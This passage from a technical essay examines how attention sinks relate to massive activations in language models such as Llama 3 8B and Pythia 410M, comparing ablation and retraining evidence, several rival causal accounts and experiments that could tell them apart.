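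Earlier work on a much smaller scale suggested the same conclusion. Gu and colleagues describe a study of very simple transformers trained on an artificial task, in which replacing the Adam optimiser with plain gradient descent eliminated massive activations but not the sink.

Released models give mixed evidence for the claim that normalising outputs prevents massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* found none in OLMo 2 7B, which normalises its sublayers' outputs. Gemma 3 also normalises them, but the same study cites reports that this normalisation produces activations above 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit format. RMSNorm caps each coordinate's magnitude at $\sqrt d$ but then multiplies it by a learned gain, which training can make large.

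### Necessary after training, dispensable before it

These results don't contradict the ablation in Llama 3 8B, because deleting a write and retraining a model answer different questions. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights of the trained model, $\hat\theta'$ the weights that result from training under a design that prevents the large write, and $Y$ the strength of the sink:

$$\Delta_{\text{model}}=Y(\hat\theta;\,m\to0)-Y(\hat\theta),\qquad \Delta_{\text{training}}=Y(\hat\theta')-Y(\hat\theta)$$

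The ablation measures $\Delta_{\text{model}}$, where every other weight stays as it was. Retraining measures $\Delta_{\text{training}}$, where all the weights can adapt.

The BOS vector could carry two signals that let a head recognise it: a massive coordinate from an early MLP and a weaker pattern from the token's embedding. To give BOS 92% of its attention in a 100-token text, the head must score BOS 7 higher than every other token. Training could produce this whole gap from the massive coordinate, or from the embedding pattern by giving it larger key weights. Both solutions would predict text equally well. Deleting the MLP's write would cut attention to BOS to 1% in a model with the first solution but have no effect in a model with the second.

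Standard training seems to favour the massive coordinate in Llama, perhaps because it is easy to learn. It is the same on every text, and one MLP supplies it to all later layers. Once the key matrices have adapted to it, training no longer pushes them to respond to anything else at BOS. If the model's design rules out the massive coordinate from the start, the key matrices adapt to another signal.

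Retraining is also an imperfect test, because a new normalisation changes every sublayer on every token, and the retrained model may form sinks by a mechanism that the original model doesn't have. Retraining can show that sinks don't require massive activations, but not what the massive activation does in Llama 3 8B.

The training runs were also short by current standards. Doubling the baseline's training data to 200 billion tokens raised the sink ratio to 63.3% and halved the largest activation. In Pythia, McClendon and colleagues found that the sink token's length became concentrated in fewer coordinates as training went on. Models trained for much longer may depend on the massive coordinates more or less than these experiments suggest.

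### Rival accounts of why the vector is there

Shi and colleagues trace massive activations to a single layer, where the RMSNorm before the MLP boosts the first token and the MLP amplifies it much further. They argue that this gives the first token's vector a rigid direction, which leads to the attention sink. Their removal experiment only partly fits this account. When they removed that layer's MLP in Qwen3-4B, the first token still developed raised activations in intermediate layers, though these faded in later ones. Other layers can evidently start the process, even if this one normally sustains it. The MLP also cannot explain the sink already present in its own layer.

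Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, reverse the order of cause and effect during training. Their argument concerns gradients, the signals that tell the optimiser how to change each weight. If $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$, the gradient that reaches the first token's value vector is

$$\nabla_{v_0}\mathcal L=\sum_t\alpha_{t0}\,g_t.$$

In a 100-token text where BOS receives 90% of the attention, the attention weights on BOS add up to about 90, compared with about 0.1 for the average other token. If the gradients $g_t$ point the same way, BOS receives about 900 times as much gradient. RMSNorm offsets this because it divides the gradient passing back through it by roughly the size of its input, so a longer BOS vector receives a smaller gradient. On this account, the attention sink forms first, and the massive activation then grows to limit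 the gradient.

To test the idea, Chen and Yao trained models of about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters with a modification called V-scale, which multiplies each value vector by a factor that depends on its length:

$$\hat v=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C}\,v$$

V-scale shrinks a short value vector with $\lVert v\rVert^2=C/9$ to a tenth of its length, along with most of the gradient passing through it, while a long one with $\lVert v\rVert^2=9C$ keeps 90% of its length. Since sink tokens have short values, V-scale reduces the gradient mainly at BOS. The retrained models kept strong sinks, but the BOS vector and the MLP outputs that produce it became clearly smaller.

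McClendon and colleagues add that the relief depends on the length of the token's vector, not on any one coordinate. When they ablated large coordinates one at a time in a model with 51 million parameters, the gradient multiplied by the token's root-mean-square size stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. The RMSNorm formula makes this result likely, so it does little to explain why training produces the large vector.

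V-scale changes the forward pass as well as the gradients, because it shortens the BOS value. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) argues that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations shorten the BOS value and so keep the sink token's content out of those tokens. If V-scale already keeps that content out, the model no longer needs a massive activation for this purpose. Scaling down the gradient at $v_0$ without changing the forward pass would separate this explanation from the gradient-based one.

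Experiments also support the mixing account. When massive activations were fully suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector brought the sink back. This suggests that the sink can disappear because an ordinary-sized BOS value mixes into the other tokens and changes their later queries, which is hard to explain with a pathway that runs only through the key. However, the paper's theory that gates can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks can't hold for every kind of gate. The input-dependent gates of Shangwen Sun and colleagues removed nearly all the sinks when each head or channel had its own gate.

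The accounts differ in what they predict for a deletion at BOS:

| Account | Expected effect of deleting the early write | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier and constant key | The sink weakens in the very next layer | The BOS key still matches most queries after the deletion |
| Single emergence layer | The sink stays in that layer and weakens afterwards | Another layer rebuilds the large vector and sustains it |
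| Gradient pressure during training | Either outcome, depending on what the heads learned to recognise | Relieving the gradient alone during training leaves the vector as large as before |
| Joint limit on mixing | The sink fades as BOS content spreads into other tokens | The sink doesn't return when the experimenter also zeroes the BOS value |

The first layer after the deletion isolates the key's effect from the value's, because the deletion can change attention there only through the BOS key. If the sink disappears in that layer, the change in the key caused it. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* measured this layer in Llama 3.2 1B and found that suppressing the massive activation roughly halved the attention to the first token, so the key accounts for a large part of the sink there. Changes in the values could cause any further loss in deeper layers.

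No ablation of a trained model can rule out gradient pressure, because no gradients flow during an ablation. Gradient pressure and the pathway could both be right, since the first explains why the vector grew and the second explains how later heads use it. Chen and Yao object that ablations change length and direction together. The tenfold scaling described earlier would answer this objection, because it barely changes the BOS vector's direction.

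### Needed here, needed in this way, needed everywhere

"The early MLP's write causes the attention sink" can mean three things, each requiring different evidence: that the sink depends on the write in this model, that the write acts through the constant key, or that attention sinks in language models generally depend on such a write.

Deleting the write and seeing the sink disappear is enough to show that one model needs the write, provided the controls rule out general damage and no other token becomes the sink. The evidence is good for Llama 3 8B, where the sink collapsed under two quite different interventions, deleting the write and clamping its coordinates. The main doubt is whether the rest of the model's attention still worked. In Pythia 410M, the results of the same two interventions count against the claim.

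A claim about the pathway needs a test of each link while the others stay intact:

- **Amplification.** Turn the MLP's input away from $s$ without changing its length. The massive coordinates should shrink with $\cos^2\theta$.
- **The constant vector.** Replace the normalised BOS input to later attention layers with $c$, which keeps only the massive coordinates. The sink should survive. It should disappear if the experimenter instead keeps everything except those coordinates and rescales the result to the usual length.
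- **The key.** In an otherwise intact run, compute only the BOS keys from the state after deletion, and leave the values and MLP inputs alone. If the sink goes, the write must act through the keys.

Ran-Milo and colleagues came close to running the last test when they changed only key weights in GPT-2 and found that about a third of the sink depended on the massive coordinates. No comparable result seems to exist for Llama 3 8B, so the pathway there remains a well-supported proposal about weights and vectors, and its final link needs a direct test.

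Not all language models need a massive write, since Pythia 410M and the DynamicTanh model have sinks without depending on one. It could still be true, for instance, that models with Llama's design usually come to rely on such a write. Showing this would require deleting the write in many such models, including several that differ only in their random seed. The seed affects which coordinates become massive. McClendon and colleagues found that three training runs of Pythia 410M had no top-three coordinates in common. A claim about a whole family of models therefore has to refer to whichever coordinates become massive, because a claim about a specific one, such as coordinate 788, can apply only to one trained model.

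The most informative experiment would combine the two methods by deleting the longest early write at the first token in both the baseline and DynamicTanh models of Shangwen Sun and colleagues, which differ in a single design choice. If only the baseline lost its sink, that would show directly that training had made the write necessary in the baseline but not in the other model.
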